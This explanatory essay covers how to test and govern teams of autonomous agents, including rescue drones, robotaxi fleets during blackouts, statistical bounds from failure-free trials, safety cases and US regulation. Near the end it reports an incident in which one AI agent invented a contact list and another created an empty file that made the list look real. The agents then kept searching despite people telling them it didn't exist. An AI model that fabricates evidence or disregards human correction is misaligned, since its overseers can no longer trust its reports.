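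Close supervision during a pilot may hide coordination faults and make a team look better than it is. Suppose each drone in the pilot has its own operator, who turns it round whenever two drones head for the same sector, and every search succeeds. The rescue service then cuts the staff to one operator for all 12 drones, and nobody has time to correct the duplicates. If the testers had logged each correction as a failure of the team, they would have foreseen the problem. A pilot may also be too small to reveal crowding. The route app, for example, added only 24 seconds to the average trip while a tenth of drivers used it.

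Test results also go out of date when the agents change. Reid and colleagues consider an LLM agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool to be effectively a different agent. A fleet that gets new software every few weeks therefore needs tests that its owner can repeat just as often.

One suggested way to allow for the gap between simulation and reality is to multiply the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the drones fail in 2% of simulated searches and the testers choose a factor of 3, the service should plan for failure in 6% of real ones. The choice of factor is a judgement. The method doesn't work when a simulation produces no failures, because the result is always zero. In that case, testers can apply the factor to the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the results.

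### How much a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, this is just under 5%. A system with a failure rate above 1% would produce 300 clean trials less than 5% of the time, so testers who see 300 clean trials can take 1% as a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. In general, the bound after n clean trials is about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials.

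But cars in one blackout are not independent trials. If ρ is the correlation between any two cars' results, n cars provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 1,000 cars count as about 20, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%. A bigger fleet hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. The formula strictly describes the precision of an average, so for a fleet with no failures it is only a rough guide.

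Testing in more events adds much more evidence than testing more cars in the same event. With the same correlation, 100 cars in one blackout count as about 17 independent cars. Ten unrelated blackouts with 100 cars each therefore count as about 168, eight times as many as one blackout with 1,000 cars.

Small events can't reveal a problem that appears only at scale. If 100 cars each need a minute of help at the same moment, 70 remote assistants can help them all within two minutes. If 1,000 cars need help, the last ones wait about a quarter of an hour. Millions of miles of ordinary driving don't reveal this problem either, because few cars need help at once. Companies and cities therefore need occasional drills with the whole fleet.

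A company could run such a drill without a power cut. Late at night, it could have all its cars send the requests they would send at a dark traffic signal, while city dispatchers call the emergency line and time the answers. The company could then repeat the drill with the cars' mobile connections switched off, either on a closed site or with a safety driver in each car.

Each drill counts as only one trial of whether the whole fleet fails. A city would need 29 drills without a fleet-wide failure to show with 95% confidence that the fleet fails in fewer than 10% of blackouts, and it is unlikely to hold that many before each software update. Even one drill can still expose an unexpected fault.

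### A safety argument for twelve drones

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2023 Dhaminda Abeywickrama and colleagues published AERoS, a process for building safety cases for the emergent behaviour of robot swarms, adapted from an earlier method for machine learning. Developers work through six stages: they define the setting, write safety requirements, gather data, design the behaviour, verify it and deploy the swarm. They add evidence to the safety case at each stage and go back if the evidence is insufficient.

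Swarms need their own process because developers program individual robots but have to guarantee what the group does. A developer can program each robot to keep two metres from its neighbour, for example, but a requirement to leave no part of the valley unsearched applies to the whole group, and no single robot can meet or break it alone.

Suppose a rescue service wants to use its 12 drones without a second search on foot. The main danger is that the team reports a valley as searched when it has missed a sector. The service decides to accept this in at most 5% of searches, provided that the drones also keep out of the way of rescue helicopters. Its argument could look like this:

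| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The team marks a sector as searched only if a drone has photographed all of it | 300 simulated searches and 30 at a closed site, with no false reports | Fog that hides the ground in the photographs |
| If a drone drops out, another takes over its sector | Tests in which staff switch off motors, radios or both | A ridge that cuts off several drones at once |
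| All drones land within two minutes of a helicopter warning | Drills with real radios | A drone that never receives the warning |
| One operator can supervise the team | Searches in which staff secretly add faults for the operator to find | A second emergency at the same time |

The 300 simulated searches show that the rate of false reports is at most about 1%. Multiplying that by a safety factor of 5 gives an estimate for real searches that is just within the 5% limit. The 30 flights at the closed site show only that the rate is below about 10%, so they are consistent with a rate within the limit but can't confirm it. The service would need 59 flights without a false report to do that.

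The last column lists the weakest points in the argument. A drone behind a ridge may miss the helicopter warning, and more drills in open country would not fix that. The developers have to change the design, for example by making each drone land when it has heard nothing for a minute. But that rule could ground half the team mid-search if they flew behind a ridge, and the developers would have to collect the evidence for the second claim again. The fog problem requires a limit on when the drones are used, such as sending people on foot instead whenever visibility is poor.

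### When no single organisation controls every agent

The rescue service can test its drones as a team because it owns all of them. The 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues for the Australian government covers agents that belong to different organisations. It distinguishes singular governance, where one organisation controls every agent, from federated governance, where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments, where no authority binds them all.

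Four agencies at one accident could form a federated system if they agreed on rules beforehand. A city street is harder to classify, because robotaxi companies have to follow the terms of their permits, but a visitor's navigation app might not be accountable to anyone in the city. The framework covers only LLM agents, so applying it to streets and incident scenes is an inference.

Its advice for federated systems starts with vocabulary. In one of its examples, two companies' agents exchange an order with the date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. One agent reads it as 18 bags on 7 March and the other as 18 crates on 3 July, although both use the same form. At an accident, the utility could take "line off" to mean that somebody has opened a switch, while the fire crew could take it to mean that the wire is safe to touch. The agencies would have to agree in advance on what each such term means.

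The framework also recommends joint testing, because no organisation can inspect the inner workings of another's agents. An agency that can't arrange a joint test can build stand-ins for the other organisations' agents, but the result is then only as reliable as its guesses about those agents.

Each organisation would keep a signed log of its own agents' actions in a common format, so that investigators can combine the records after a failure. The signature stops an agency from quietly changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that an action happened. The organisations would also share incident reports, so that the police, for example, learn about a fault in the utility's agent before it affects them.

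Finally, somebody would monitor all the agents together and use circuit breakers, which slow or pause activity when it passes a set limit. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading when prices fall sharply. The framework advises hiding some limits from participants so that their agents can't exploit them. Hiding them would be a mistake for vehicles in an emergency, since dispatchers and passengers need to know when a service may slow or stop.

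Reid and colleagues present these measures as options and acknowledge that standards for evaluating multi-agent systems are still missing. A city that adopted all the measures would still need drills to find out whether they work.

### What regulators require

Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to have state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company must acknowledge, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, have a recording device and can reach a "minimal risk condition" if the driving system fails. It must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles.

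The conditions do not require test results, a drill or a limit on how many cars may stop at once. In the industry's usage, a minimal risk condition is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A hundred cars could each stop this way and together block a ring road.

Emergency crews also have many plans to learn. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans from 16 companies. Austin crews trained to handle Tesla's Cybercabs in September as severe weather approached (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*). Such training helps a crew deal with one company's cars, but if cars from three fleets block a junction, the crew may have to follow three plans.

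The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) may intervene only when a vehicle's operation could cause serious bodily injury, which includes creating a substantial risk of death, according to its information sheet for police, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). A robotaxi that delays an ambulance on its way to a heart attack patient might meet that test, but one that holds up a bus for 40 minutes probably wouldn't.

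The procedure is also too slow to clear a road the same evening, though it can remove an unsafe operator over weeks or months. The department first gives the company time to correct the problem. If the company doesn't correct it, the company can request a review of the department's decision and then a hearing. If the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the department's request for one, the company gets its authorisation back.

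NHTSA, the American federal road-safety regulator, has so far relied on pressure. In July 2026 it wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles driving into emergency scenes or blocking ambulances and firefighters. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" in the letter. Engineers use the term for a design that falls short even though no part has broken. The agency also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

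The passages in HSToday's *DOT Warns Autonomous Vehicles Must Safely Interact With First Responders* call the letter a "call to action" and announce meetings to hear the developers' solutions, although The Next Web describes it as a directive. Those passages set no maximum delay for an ambulance and no test that a fleet must pass. NHTSA has announced work on safety standards for driverless vehicles. In August, it was still collecting comments on interim guidance for exemptions that would let companies deploy these vehicles commercially (NHTSA, 2026).

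California gives emergency officials a faster tool under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties began in July 2026. An official can send a company a message that marks an area on the map, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so the cars may take longer to leave, and a car that is stuck or offline may not leave at all. The company must also staff a phone line for emergency services, and police can issue it a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. The state's motor vehicle department can also restrict a service quickly, as it did with Waymo's motorway rides in November.

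### When to stop a fleet and who decides

A company needs to decide before an emergency when it will pause its service. In the earlier example of a queue for remote help, a half-hour surge left a backlog of 600 requests, which took another 100 minutes to clear. If the company had ended the surge as soon as requests exceeded the helpers' capacity for five minutes in a row, the backlog would have reached only 100 and cleared in about 17 minutes. This rule would occasionally cause a false alarm, for instance after a concert, so the company could first keep new cars out of the affected district and pause the whole city only if the backlog kept growing.

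Reid and colleagues recommend a similar limit on the workload of people who supervise agents. When the workload gets too high, the options they list include pausing less important agents, adding reviewers or making the agents wait. Waiting is reasonable for an agent that processes insurance claims, but a robotaxi that waits at a junction blocks the road.

Suspending bookings leaves the cars on the street, so a stop order should also state where they must go. If 300 cars have to leave a district and the roads out can take 20 more cars a minute, clearing them takes at least 15 minutes. Cars near fire stations and hospitals should go first.

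Somebody must also have the authority to give the order. During the San Francisco blackout, the mayor had to phone the head of Waymo. A sensible arrangement would let the incident commander clear the streets around a scene and leave city-wide orders to the emergency operations centre, which can see whether people are using the cars to evacuate. The companies would have to verify each order, because a forged one could strand thousands of passengers. Cars that have lost their connection can't receive orders, so they must still be able to park safely by themselves.

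Ordering several companies' agents to halt at once also raises a legal problem. Reid and colleagues note that, in open environments, it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have after ordering the whole system to halt. An official who fears a lawsuit may hesitate, so lawmakers should settle this before the next earthquake.

### Shared institutions or better agents

Bariach and Law argued in *Noema* in November 2026 that safety has to be built into the institutions that agents share. The strongest support for this view comes from failures in which no agent did anything wrong, as when two cars pull to opposite sides in front of an ambulance. Competition can also put cooperative agents at a disadvantage. If one company's dispatch agents leave spare crews for others and its rivals' agents reserve every crew they can, the first company ends up with none unless a limit on reservations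 applies to everyone.

One reason to improve each agent is that many group failures start with one agent's mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors. A company can also improve its own agents without waiting for anyone else, as Waymo did after the blackout.

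An incident from the AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, supports both the case for more reliable models and the case for better shared systems. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event, and OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A more reliable model might never have invented the list, and a shared file system that recorded each file's creator and source could have exposed the mistake whichever agent made it.

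A useful test for choosing between the two approaches is whether the failure would remain if every agent did its own job perfectly. Better software can fix a car that ignores flashing lights, but cars with conflicting conventions for pulling over need a common rule, even if each follows its own convention perfectly. The failures during the blackout called for both, because Waymo's cars sent too many requests for help and the city had no quick way to move them.

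Shared institutions also create a risk, because one bad rule affects every fleet. If a city requires all driverless cars to pull right for an ambulance, they may all block it on a street where roadworks have closed the right-hand side. Cities should therefore test common rules in the same stages as the agents that must follow them.
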